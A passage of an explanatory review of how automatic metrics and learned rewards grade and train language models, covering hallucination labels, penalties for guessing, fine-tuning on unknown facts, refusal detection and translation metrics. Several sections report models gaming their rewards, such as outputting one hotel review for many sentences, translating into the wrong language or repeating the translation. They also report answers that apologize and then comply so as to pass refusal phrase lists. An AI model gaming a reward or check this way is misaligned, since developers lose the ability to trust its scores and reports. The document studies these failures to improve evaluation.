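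The wrong labels made detectors look better than they were. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen hallucination a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct answer. A useless detector scores 0.5. With ROUGE-L labels, a detector based on the model's uncertainty about each word scored 0.852 on the Mistral answers. With labels from the LLM judge, which agreed with people much more often, it scored 0.584. The paper calls this a drop of 45.9%, but it divides the difference by the lower score, and the drop relative to the original score is 31%. But on trivia questions with a Llama model, switching to the judge's labels raised the same method's score from 0.733 to 0.789.

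Length explains much of the inflation. ROUGE-L marks nearly all long answers as false, so a detector that mainly measures length will match its labels. When the researchers repeated the same sentences several times, the AUROC on the search queries rose from 0.852 to 0.964. The average length of several sampled answers did about as well as some of the sophisticated detectors, even when scored against the judge's labels.

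The problem is older than chatbots. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) reports that leading summarization systems evaluated with ROUGE, BLEU and METEOR put hallucinated content in 25% of their summaries.

A detector needs each answer labeled separately by someone who can check the facts. Pairwise preferences wouldn't supply the missing labels, because the better of two answers may still be false.

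### Admitting ignorance

The LLM judge in that study counted a refusal to answer as a hallucination, so "I don't know" got the same label as an invented date. Exact-match grading also treats them alike, because it gives 1 point for the reference answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ on average, so guessing is better than saying "I don't know" whenever $p$ is above zero. This is true even of a random guess at someone's birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing scores better under any grading that gives only 0 or 1 and never rewards abstaining.

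Scoring by word overlap makes the problem worse, because even a guess with no chance of being right can earn points. If the reference is "she was born on 4 March 1961", the answer "she was born on 9 June 1958" has a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.57, while "I do not know" scores 0.

Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for errors. The developer chooses a confidence threshold $t$ and subtracts $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, while "I don't know" still earns 0. Guessing is then worthwhile only if

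$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p > t$. Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points. (The paper gives 2 for the middle one, but its own formula gives 3.) The expected score of a guess is then:

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
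| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The penalty also changes which answers GRPO reinforces. Suppose a group of eight answers contains one correct guess, five wrong guesses and two admissions of ignorance. Under exact match, the correct guess has an advantage of 2.65 and the other seven answers all have −0.38, so training discourages admitting ignorance as much as guessing wrong. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong guess, the correct guess has an advantage of 2.12, the wrong guesses −0.71 and the admissions +0.71.

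Most tests of language models have no such penalty. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses an LLM judge that scores answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a "fair" answer containing a hallucination. Training a model to be more honest may therefore lower its benchmark scores.

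Kalai and colleagues would also state the threshold in the prompt, to tell the model which rule applies. Models don't automatically follow such an instruction. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B abstained by default only when its confidence fell below about 39%. Setting a threshold in the prompt influenced the model's decisions, but they depended too little on its confidence. Training can instead build the threshold into the reward. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) derives rewards under which a model scores better by abstaining when its confidence is below a chosen level.

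A rater who knows the answer can rank a correct answer first, an admission of ignorance second and a wrong answer last. Exact match gives the last two the same score. But the ranking alone doesn't determine when a guess is worth the risk. If nearly all raters agree on both comparisons, a Bradley-Terry reward model will learn about the same reward gap between a correct answer and an admission of ignorance as between an admission and a wrong answer. It then favors guessing whenever the guess has more than about a 50% chance of being right, which may be fine for trivia but too risky for advice about medicines.

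Raters who don't check the facts may reverse the last two. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that reward models often give higher scores to confident, detailed answers, whether or not they are correct. If so, preference training also encourages guessing.

### Copying facts the model doesn't know

Training directly on accurate references could avoid the grading problem, but an accurate reference can still contain a fact that the model never learned. Supervised fine-tuning then makes the model more likely to state a specific claim that it has no grounds to make. The model can memorize that one fact, but it may also learn to give a specific answer whenever it is unsure.

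Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using short factual questions and Google's PaLM 2-S. Before training, they asked the model each question many times and classed the fact as unknown if it never produced the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on sets with different shares of unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

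The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Stopping early therefore did little harm, because the model had not yet memorized most of them. With longer training, accuracy fell. In a set with only unknown facts, overall accuracy was 37.5% after early stopping and 25.8% once the model had learned the whole set. On questions that it had reliably answered before any fine-tuning, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8% over the same period. A simple regression captured most of the variation:

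$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model had learned, and $u$ is the same share for unknown facts. Learning an unknown fact lowered performance about as much as learning a known one raised it.

Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the reference with "I don't know" for every unknown fact. In a set that was half unknown, the results after early stopping were:

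| References for unknown facts | Questions answered | Accuracy on those | Right, share of all | Wrong, share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 100% | 43.0% | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| "I don't know" | 58.7% | 61.8% | 36.3% | 22.4% |

The second model gave far fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so exact match would rank it lower. With a penalty of 1 point per error, it would score about +14 per 100 questions and the first model −14. Longer training didn't reduce its accuracy on the questions it answered.

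Researchers have since disputed why accuracy falls. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect in smaller open models, where accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell by about 15 percentage points from its peak. They then taught a model invented facts about places with either realistic names, such as "Bergadena", or random codes. With a million new facts, the realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, and the codes by no more than 4. If the model were simply learning to guess, both kinds should have lowered accuracy equally.

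Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly interfere with stored facts about similar things. Penalizing changes in the model's output probabilities reduced the loss from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned the new facts. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* that learning new facts weakened the model's attention to the key names in a question, and that a small amount of familiar material late in training largely restored it.

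This evidence concerns forgetting, though, because the held-out questions covered facts the model had learned. They can't show whether it also became more likely to make up answers about facts it had never learned. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) suggests such a change. When a model faced an unfamiliar question, its wrong answers tended to resemble the reference answers to unfamiliar questions in its training data. If those references were "I don't know", the model tended to give that answer too.

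Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, extended the test to longer answers. They split references into separate claims and asked Qwen 3 4B differently worded questions to see which claims it could recall. They built training sets with the same prompts and the same number of refusals, but different shares of known claims. Asked for 500 short biographies, the model trained only on known claims declined 214 times, and Wikipedia supported 51.8% of the claims in its other answers. The model trained on half known and half unknown claims declined 13 times, and Wikipedia supported 39.5% of its claims. The first model also made fewer supported claims in total, 2,679 compared with 4,268, so it became more reliable partly by saying less.

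A related version of this method had a drawback outside biographies. The model declined 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, and most of those prompts asked for creative writing.

Becker and colleagues also tested public versions of OLMo 3 7B from successive training stages, which gives some evidence on preferences:

| Training stage | Biographies declined | Supported claims | Share of claims supported | Share supported, broader test |
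|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9 | 4,638 | 30.7% | 77.9% |
| Then DPO | 200 | 5,230 | 45.7% | 76.6% |
| Then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | 229 | 4,860 | 51.8% | 78.5% |

After DPO, the model declined to write many more biographies and still made more supported claims in the ones it wrote. Unsupported claims fell from about 10,500 to 6,200. But results barely changed on the broader test, which covers 500 people, places and other subjects. The training stages also used different data, so the gain may not come from training on preferences. Reward models have gaps in their knowledge too, and *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples* reports that reward model hallucinations can significantly undermine training for factual accuracy.

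An overlap reward may avoid part of the problem because GRPO reinforces only what the model can already produce. This could be one reason Chang and colleagues' BLEU-trained model made better-supported claims than their supervised one.

### Style without substance

The mismatch is probably greatest when the references come from a model that knows more than the model being trained. In early 2023, many developers fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some claimed that their models nearly matched ChatGPT. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models of up to 13 billion parameters this way and measured what the models had learned.

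The style transferred very well. The share of matching words between the model's answers and ChatGPT's rose from 19.5% to 42.5%, close to the 49.2% between two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt. GPT-4 judged 98% of the imitator's answers to have an authoritative tone, up from 57% before training. Factual accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, went the other way:

| Training | 7B model | 13B model |
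|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 20% |
| Broad collection of ChatGPT conversations | 10% | 15% |
| ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions | 22% | 27% |
| ChatGPT itself | 31% | 31% |

Scores on a reference-matching metric would have risen steadily while the imitation model became less accurate. In one example, the model explained a reinforcement learning method using the same structure as ChatGPT, with an overview, a list and a summary, but its explanation was completely wrong.

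Preference judgments didn't reveal the problem either. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitator's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better, and GPT-4, used as a judge, showed the same trends. Both kinds of judgment rewarded the style, so neither would have been a good training signal here. A useful comparison would have required experts or people with time to check facts.

Imitation worked better on a narrow task, as the third row shows. The imitators also produced less toxic text than the original models because they learned to decline as ChatGPT did. Declining needs little new knowledge, which may be why it was easier to copy than facts.

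Since then, small models have become much stronger and training sets much larger, and imitation can clearly teach more than tone. In Becker and colleagues' tests, moving Qwen 3 4B from 3,468 training examples to the far larger Tülu 3 collection raised its instruction-following score from 57.5% to 71.7%, but the share of supported claims in the biographies it wrote fell from 36.0% to 34.4%.

The pattern Gudibande and colleagues found can still occur. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Alpaca, a set of answers from an OpenAI model. An LLM judge preferred the fine-tuned model's answers 50.5% of the time, up from 38.8% before training, but the model's accuracy on held-out facts fell 7.4 points from its peak. The penalty on changes in output raised the preference rate slightly, to 52.3%, and limited the loss in accuracy to 1.7 points. Gekhman and colleagues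 note that Meta adjusted its data too, aligning Llama 3's fine-tuning examples with what the model had learned in pretraining.

### Recognizing a refusal

Copying a refusal is easier than checking whether a model has really refused. The cheapest method searches an answer for stock phrases. The list in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) includes "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and "I cannot". *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) used 30 such phrases to label about 215,000 answers at no cost.

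Suppose someone asks an assistant for a colleague's medical records, and the reference is "I'm sorry but I can't help with that".

| Answer | Contains a listed phrase | ROUGE-1 F1 | Protects the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| I'm sorry but I can't help with that officially here are his records | Yes | 0.76 | No |
| His records are private so ask him directly | No | 0 | Yes |

Both methods get both answers wrong. The first answer apologizes and then complies, and the second refuses in its own words and suggests what to do instead. If either method were used as a reward, it would teach the model to open with an apology regardless of what followed.

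Partial compliance is also hard to score by matching refusal phrases. *GuidedBench* (2025) describes some answers that agree to a harmful request and then stop without giving anything useful, and others that offer only general advice. General advice can be safe even if it contains no refusal phrase. Whether partial help is acceptable depends on what it enables, which a list of phrases can't determine.

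The two papers that used phrase lists acknowledge such errors but don't report how often they occur. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* found that its list caught most refusals of harmless requests and differed slightly from human labels on harmful ones. Error rates are available for graders that assess the whole answer, and even these make mistakes:

- In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), the best grader matched human labels on 92.3% of answers in one dataset. Of the answers that people had judged safe, it wrongly marked 5.8% as harmful compliance.
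- In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a combination of three automated graders agreed with people on 89.0% of 600 examples. But it missed 33% of the harmful answers in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity.

These rates matter most when harmful compliance is rare. Suppose a model complies with 1% of harmful requests, and a grader catches every case but also flags 5.8% of the safe answers. The measured compliance rate would be about 6.7%, and roughly 85% of the flagged answers would be safe. Penalizing the model for flagged answers would then mostly penalize good refusals.

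A preference judgment handles unusual wording better, because a rater can see that the second answer protects the records and the first doesn't. But recognizing harmful help in biology may require an expert, and the people who labeled the examples for *AI Security Leaderboard* specialized in testing AI systems, not in the subjects themselves. Comparisons also lack a fixed standard. If both sampled answers reveal the records, the rater still has to choose one, and DPO will then favor an unsafe answer over a slightly worse one. A developer can prevent this by asking raters whether each answer is acceptable before they compare the two.

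## Do learned metrics have the same weaknesses?

Because learned metrics are trained on human ratings, they can give a high score to an answer that expresses the reference's meaning in different words. For example, a learned metric can score "combining them is dangerous so avoid it" highly against the reference "do not take these two medicines together", while ROUGE gives it 0 because the two share no words.

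A learned metric that uses a reference still depends on that reference being right, although weak references in WMT25 hurt COMET-22 much less than chrF or BLEU. It also still combines all errors into a single score, so good wording elsewhere can offset a serious mistake.

Learned metrics have a new weakness in that they can be unreliable on unfamiliar text. Unsmoothed BLEU gives a score of zero to any candidate that shares no words with the reference, but a neural metric has no such guarantee. Its developers fit it to rated translations, most of them from ordinary systems, and this doesn't determine how it scores other kinds of text. Some nonsense may score very well, and a model trained against the metric can learn to produce it.

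### Wrong numbers and names

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, looked for COMET's weaknesses by letting it choose translations. For each of about 1,000 sentences in each direction between German and English, they sampled 100 translations from a model. Minimum Bayes risk decoding then picked one, using the other samples as references. They did this with BLEU, chrF++ (a version of chrF that also counts words) and two versions of COMET.

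COMET often picked a translation with the wrong number or name, even when most samples had the right one. In one example, a musician leaves his band in 1970. COMET picked a translation that has 1980, while chrF++ picked one with the right year.

| Metric used to choose | Numbers translated wrongly, both directions | Match on people's names, English to German |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 4.4% | 62.5 |
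| chrF++ | 4.6% | 62.4 |
| COMET, 2020 version | 7.2% | 54.2 |
| COMET, 2021 version | 16.6% | 53.3 |

The last column is an F1 score against the names in a human translation. A second human translation scored 77.7, so the measure is imperfect. From German to English, the 2020 version of COMET did about as well on names as BLEU (65.3 and 65.1), so the evidence is less consistent for names than for numbers.

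An earlier WMT test found that COMET usually scores a correct translation above a copy with swapped numbers. Both results can be true, because the copy differs from the original only in its numbers, while real candidates differ in many ways. Their ranking then depends on how much a wrong number lowers the score compared with other faults.

Amrhein and Sennrich tested COMET by making small changes to a human translation. In German-to-English translation, changing one digit of a number lowered the 2020 version's score by 0.024 on average, while changing one letter of a random noun lowered it by 0.270. A translation with the wrong year can therefore score higher than one with the right year and a misspelled noun. Replacing the whole number lowered the score by only 0.064. For comparison, the scores of two human translations of the same sentence differed by 0.111 on average. BLEU and chrF++ were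 more sensitive to changes in numbers and names than to changes in nouns.

The comparison with imperfect samples wasn't the only cause. When the researchers scored changed translations against two human references instead, COMET's penalties grew, but the penalty for a changed noun was still about five times the penalty for a changed number.

The researchers then tried to repair COMET by adding about 61,000 examples with wrong numbers or names, given lower ratings, to its 640,000 training examples. With the largest rating penalty, translations chosen with COMET had fewer wrong numbers and names, but at least one of BLEU and chrF++ still did better in every comparison. The researchers suspect that COMET's underlying language model represents different numbers, and different rare names, very similarly, and that further training can't easily change this.

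The study covers one metric and one pair of languages. The model's usual translation method, which searches for a highly probable sentence, made fewer of these errors than any of the four selection methods. COMET's weakness may therefore do little harm when COMET is used to evaluate ordinary translations, but more when it is used to choose translations or train models. The researchers also noticed a few translations that reversed the meaning of the source, as dropping "not" from advice about medicines would.

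### The same hotel review for every sentence

Training can change what a model writes, rather than only selecting from what it already writes. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* tested six metrics as rewards, using minimum risk training on translation between English and three other languages (German, Chinese and Finnish). Each model first learned from references in the usual way, then continued training on one metric. The researchers kept the version that scored highest on that metric.

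BLEU, BERTScore, BLEURT and COMET were introduced earlier. UniTE is a learned metric similar to COMET, and the researchers ran it both with and without the source sentence. BARTScore measures how probable a text is under the language model BART. For translation into English, it compared the translation with the reference, and for the other directions it used only the source.

The table shows how far each metric moved from its starting value when English-to-German training maximized the metric on the left.

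| Reward | BLEU | BERTScore | BARTScore | BLEURT | COMET | UniTE, reference only | UniTE, reference and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BERTScore | +1% | +1% | 0% | +1% | +5% | +4% | +4% |
| BARTScore | −100% | −177% | +92% | −80% | −574% | −397% | −386% |
| BLEURT | −100% | −107% | −20% | +15% | −435% | −423% | −409% |
| COMET | −15% | −3% | −1% | +2% | +13% | +11% | +10% |
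| UniTE, reference only | −32% | −12% | −3% | 0% | +3% | +19% | +18% |
| UniTE, reference and source | −39% | −15% | −4% | −2% | −4% | +22% | +22% |

A fall of 100% means the score reached zero, and a larger fall means it became negative. BLEU didn't change because the researchers had already used it to choose the starting model.

Training on BLEURT raised the BLEURT score by 15% but ruined the translations. The model translated 689 of the 3,003 test sentences as the same clumsy German hotel review, which praises the location and the helpful staff, and another 386 as a copy that differed in one capital letter. This review scores 0.87 on BLEURT against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you." These are high scores, since most BLEURT scores lie between 0 and 1. This version of the model also had the best BLEURT score, so the normal practice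 of keeping the highest-scoring version selected it.

BARTScore failed in a similar way. After training on it, the model's two most common German-to-English outputs were both "Mallorca!" repeated many times, and it produced one or the other for 278 test sentences. Training on BARTScore also lowered scores on the other metrics in all six translation directions. BLEURT worked well as a reward for translation into English, where COMET and UniTE rose along with it, but failed for translation out of English.

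The researchers propose a different cause for each failure. The German-English training data contain many nearly identical hotel reviews, so the translation model could easily produce another one. BLEURT's developers trained it on data from similar sources, plus many synthetic examples, which may have led it to accept such text. BARTScore's problem seems to come from its design, since a language model gives high probability to simple repetition. In another test, the researchers scored only how probable the reference was given the translation. The translation model then learned a suffix that it could add to a correct translation without lowering the score.

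These explanations fit the outputs, but the researchers didn't test them by, for example, removing the hotel reviews and training again.

One of the two fixes that worked was to mix minimum risk training with the supervised loss, as Paulus and colleagues had done with ROUGE. Results were best when the BLEURT objective had 40% or 60% of the weight. Scores on the learned metrics then rose, while scores on the word-overlap and embedding metrics stayed stable.

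The other repair combined BLEURT with a second metric, either BERTScore or COMET. The researchers tested it by measuring the entropy of the outputs, a measure of how varied they are. For 3,003 sentences, the maximum entropy is $\log_2 3003$, or 11.55 bits, reached when no two outputs are the same. The reference translations had an entropy of 11.55 bits. The outputs of the model trained on BLEURT alone had 6.58 bits, about the same as if it had produced only 96 different sentences equally often. Adding either metric to the reward brought the entropy back to 11.55 bits.

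The researchers credit the repairs to word-level information, which the supervised loss and BERTScore both supply. But COMET scores whole sentences, and adding it worked too. It may be enough that the second metric doesn't give a high score to the same nonsense.

The experiment had no human ratings, so the researchers could recognize a failure only when the metrics disagreed or the outputs were obviously bad. Training on COMET or UniTE lowered BLEU in all six translation directions. The lower scores could mean that the translations improved but used different words from the references, or that COMET and UniTE share a flaw.

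A third approach is to keep retraining the scorer on the model's latest output. In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a scorer that could tell GPT-4o's subtitle translations from those of a weaker starting model with 99.5% accuracy. When they used it as a reward, its scores kept rising, but the model learned to add content that wasn't in the source and ended up worse than one that had simply copied GPT-4o's translations. The scorer had never seen this kind of text. They improved the results by alternating between training the model and training the scorer. They also had the scorer predict BLEU, which made training more stable.

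### Translations in the wrong language

The next failure comes from quality estimation, which scores translations without a reference. Developers need it for languages with few existing translations. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) wanted to improve translation among 101 languages using only untranslated text. They chose MetricX as the reward because it can score a translation from the source alone.

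MetricX scores run from −25 to 0, where 0 is best. In one example, the task was to translate a French sentence into German. An Italian translation scored −0.35 and a French paraphrase scored −0.37, both nearly perfect, even though neither was in German.

GRPO quickly exploited this. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter translation model called LLaMAX with different rewards:

| Reward | Output in the wrong language | Average length in tokens | BLEU on word pieces |
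|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.7% | 83.0 | 15.7 |
| MetricX only | 92.4% | 40.0 | 1.5 |
| MetricX and a language check | 4.0% | 79.1 | 12.4 |
| Full reward | 4.4% | 65.2 | 18.1 |
| Human reference | 0% | 62.0 | |

(The BLEU column covers translation out of seven main languages.)

A much smaller model used a different trick: it wrote its translation twice in every output. MetricX's developers trained it to work with or without a reference by joining the texts into one input. The second copy of the translation sat where a reference would normally be, so MetricX compared the translation with itself.

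The full reward, called WALAR, has three parts. A program first identifies the language of the translation, after another program has masked any words from other languages. A translation in the wrong language gets −25. Otherwise, the reward is

$$r = r_{\text{MetricX}} + 20\, r_{\text{align}}$$

where $r_{\text{align}}$ measures how many words of the source and the translation correspond. To compute it, the researchers compare the embeddings of the words in both texts, and count a pair as aligned if the similarity is above a threshold in both directions. With $a$ aligned pairs, $m$ source words and $n$ words in the translation, the score is

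$$r_{\text{align}} = \frac{2a}{m+n}$$

This has the same form as ROUGE-1 F1, but it matches meanings across languages and compares the translation with the source. Suppose two candidate translations of a 10-word source each have eight aligned pairs. The first has 10 words and a MetricX score of −3. The second adds 10 words of invented detail and has a MetricX score of −2. The second would score higher on MetricX alone, but with the alignment term the rewards are 13 and about 8.7, so the first wins.

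The alignment term fixed overlong output, a fault that learned metrics largely failed to detect. When the reward included only MetricX and the language check, the model wrote too much and its BLEU score fell below the starting model's. Yet its score on xCOMET, a learned metric used for evaluation with a reference, rose from 65.7 to 70.8. The model trained with the full reward scored slightly lower, at 70.3.

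Across 1,414 language directions, the full reward raised LLaMAX's average BLEU score from 17.3 to 19.5 and its xCOMET score from 65.0 to 71.3. Two other starting models also improved, but by less. Since MetricX was part of the reward, the researchers also had Gemini 3 Flash judge the translations using a reference. Its average score for LLaMAX rose from 57.3 to 67.0 out of 100.

Native speakers then compared translations from before and after training, without knowing which was which:

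| Direction | Trained model better | Equal | Starting model better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijani to Portuguese | 42% | 34% | 24% |
| English to Kannada | 51% | 39% | 10% |

The human ratings support the full method in these two directions. They don't show how much each part of the reward contributed, because people compared only the final model with the starting one.

Liu and colleagues found these failures in metrics that don't use a reference. A reference in the target language should make a translation in the wrong language easier to detect, but a reward that uses one can still fail to enforce the target language. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to write accurate, easy-to-read translations. The reward was the sum of BLEURT, which uses a reference, and an automatic readability score.

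For English to Chinese, the share of output that wasn't in Chinese rose from 14.7% to 68.7% as the model exploited the readability score, and BLEURT fell from 0.69 to 0.62. An example from English to Japanese shows why BLEURT didn't prevent this. A simple English paraphrase scored 0.57 on BLEURT and 0.99 on readability, while a Japanese translation scored 0.69 and 0.40. The Japanese text was only 0.12 higher on BLEURT, but the English was 0.59 higher on readability.

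GRPO responds mainly to whichever reward varies most within a group of answers. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are $1/\sqrt{26}$ and $5/\sqrt{26}$, or about 0.20 and 0.98. Ichihara and colleagues therefore standardize each reward separately before adding them:

$$A_g = \sum_{i} \frac{R_i(g) - \text{mean}(R_i)}{\text{std}(R_i)}$$

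where $R_i(g)$ is the $i$-th reward for answer $g$. Both rewards in the example then have a correlation of about 0.71 with the advantage. This change reduced non-Chinese output to 5.6%. A direct penalty for the wrong language worked even better, reducing it to 1.2% with ordinary GRPO and 0.6% with the modified version. But a penalty only works for a failure the developer already knows about.

### Using related metrics to train and evaluate

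A developer who uses COMET to train a translation system and then reports its COMET scores can't tell whether the translations improved or the system learned to exploit the metric's flaws. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) use the term "metric interference" for cases where the same metric, or a closely related one, is used both to influence a system's output and to evaluate it. A metric can influence output when developers use it to train the system, choose the training data or select among finished translations.

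The selection test used Tower-v2-7B, a translation model that generated 20 candidate translations per sentence. The table shows English-to-Chinese results. MetricX is an error score here, so lower is better.

| Metric used to choose | COMET | BLEURT | MetricX | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2 | 72.9 | 1.40 | 43.2 | 44.5 |
| COMET | 88.4 | 72.6 | 1.30 | 39.8 | 40.2 |
| BLEURT | 87.1 | 74.3 | 1.29 | 38.9 | 39.1 |
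| chrF | 87.2 | 72.8 | 1.42 | 43.5 | 44.0 |

Each metric gave its highest score to the translations it had selected. Translations selected by COMET and BLEURT also scored higher on MetricX, which was not used for selection, but clearly lower on chrF and BLEU. LLM judges had the same problem. When the judge Prometheus 2 selected Chinese-to-English translations, the average score it gave rose from 3.54 to 4.06, but the COMET score fell from 81.6 to 80.8.

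To separate real gains from inflated ones, Pombal and colleagues compared selection by COMET with an improvement that involved no metric, replacing the 7B model with a 70B version. With the larger model, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of sentences. When COMET was used to select translations, that fell to about 63%, and for roughly a third of sentences COMET rose while chrF fell. Even when chrF stayed the same, COMET rose by almost two points on average. Without interference, a gain of that size would mean people prefer the new system about 95% of the time.

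In WMT24, a larger Tower model that selected its translations with COMET ranked first in all 11 language pairs on automatic metrics but not in human evaluation.

Learned metrics often share training data and underlying language models, so the usual advice to evaluate with a different metric may not help. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, BLEURT and BERTScore, which both build on BERT, had a correlation of 0.82 for translation out of English, despite BLEURT's failures there. For pairs of WMT24 systems that included the Tower model, COMET, xCOMET and MetricX had soft pairwise accuracies of 0.828, 0.820 and 0.822 against human rankings, so switching from COMET to either of the others would not have improved agreement.

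A developer couldn't rely on chrF either, which scored only 0.596 on the same pairs. If a learned metric rises while an overlap metric falls, the translations may be worse, or they may just use different words.

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MINTADJUST, which is trained to predict COMET scores from several other metrics, using translations that COMET didn't influence. Its predictions then replace the inflated COMET scores. The main version barely changed agreement with people (0.828 before and after), although it helped a little more among the strongest systems. A version that used only reference-based metrics and was trained on other systems' translations reached 0.866.

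Interference was milder when metrics were used only to select the training data. The researchers trained versions of a small model, each on 80,000 sentence pairs selected from a pool of 10 million, either at random or with one of three quality-estimation metrics. On each of these three metrics, the model trained on data selected with that metric scored highest. But most metrics, including chrF and BLEU, showed higher scores for filtered data than for random data, so much of the improvement was probably real. Which filter scored best varied by metric.

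The WMT25 organizers faced the same problem when they published an automatic ranking before the human ratings were ready. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) combined three learned metrics with two LLM judges for most language pairs. They warned that some teams had optimized their systems for these metrics, and that averaging doesn't fully solve this because learned metrics correlate with each other. Some teams had also used the same LLM-judge method as a reward.

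For English to Egyptian Arabic, this ranking put the 7B system Shy-hunyuan-MT first and Gemini 2.5 Pro eighth. COMETKiwi scored Shy-hunyuan-MT at 0.658 and Gemini at 0.552, but GPT-4.1 as a judge scored them at 75.0 and 84.5. The two scorers may measure different qualities, so their disagreement doesn't prove that anyone had optimized for COMETKiwi. Kocmi and colleagues left such questions to the human evaluation, which replaced the preliminary ranking.

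### A learned reward that beat ROUGE

The failures so far come mostly from translation. For longer answers to general requests, a small learned metric worked better than overlap. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, built PrefBERT, which has 150 million parameters and reads a reference together with an answer. They trained it on about 19,000 answers that came with quality ratings from 1 to 5. It learned to predict each rating $s$ on a scale from 0 to 1,

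$$r = \frac{s-1}{4}$$

by minimizing the squared error. A rating of 4, for example, becomes 0.75.

The researchers then used PrefBERT, ROUGE-L and BERTScore as rewards to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO. The prompts came from three collections of questions and instructions. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5. Four of the paper's authors also rated answers to 150 prompts without seeing which model had written them.

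| Training | GPT-4 rating | Human rating | Human rating of 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 3.21 | 37.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.59 | 1.93 | 13.4% |
| ROUGE-L reward | 3.37 | 3.31 | 41.7% |
| BERTScore reward | 3.49 | 3.23 | 41.5% |
| PrefBERT reward | 3.98 | 3.36 | 51.0% |

PrefBERT did best on every measure, but the size of its advantage in human judgments is unclear. Its overall human rating is only 0.05 above ROUGE-L's, but that rating may be wrong because it is lower than PrefBERT's average on each of the three collections, all of which were between 3.5 and 3.6. Weighting the collections equally gives 3.55 for PrefBERT and 3.20 for ROUGE-L. The 9-point difference in the last column is larger, but with 150 prompts it could be partly due to chance.

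GPT-4 judged the model worse after training on ROUGE-L than before. Chang and colleagues had success with BLEU, but their models started without the developer's instruction training and sometimes gave irrelevant answers. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct already answered most requests sensibly, so its answers had fewer large differences that overlap could measure. The ROUGE-L reward rose by only about 0.05 during training.

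The references were also poor. Many were casual explanations from Reddit, and supervised fine-tuning on the full set lowered the GPT-4 rating by one point. PrefBERT still improved the model, which suggests that a learned metric, unlike an overlap metric, can reward answers that are better than the reference.

PrefBERT may also have rewarded features that have little to do with the reference. After training, 81% of the model's answers used formatting such as headings and lists, up from 29%. Annotators often found these answers easier to read, so the change may have been a real improvement. But a reward for formatting would also favor a well-formatted answer with a wrong fact, and the study didn't measure factual accuracy separately. Training made only one pass over about 29,500 prompts, so the results don't show whether much longer training would expose a flaw like BLEURT's hotel review.

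## Do reward models trained on preferences escape these failures?

A reward model trained on preferences needs no reference, so it can't penalize an answer for differing from one. But its scores are still learned, and training can exploit its errors much as translation models exploited BLEURT's.

### One job, two research fields

In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that reward models and evaluation metrics do the same job. Both score generated text, and the score should match human judgment. He also argues that researchers in the two fields face the same problems, including misleading cues, reward hacking and weak meta-evaluation, but seldom learn from each other.

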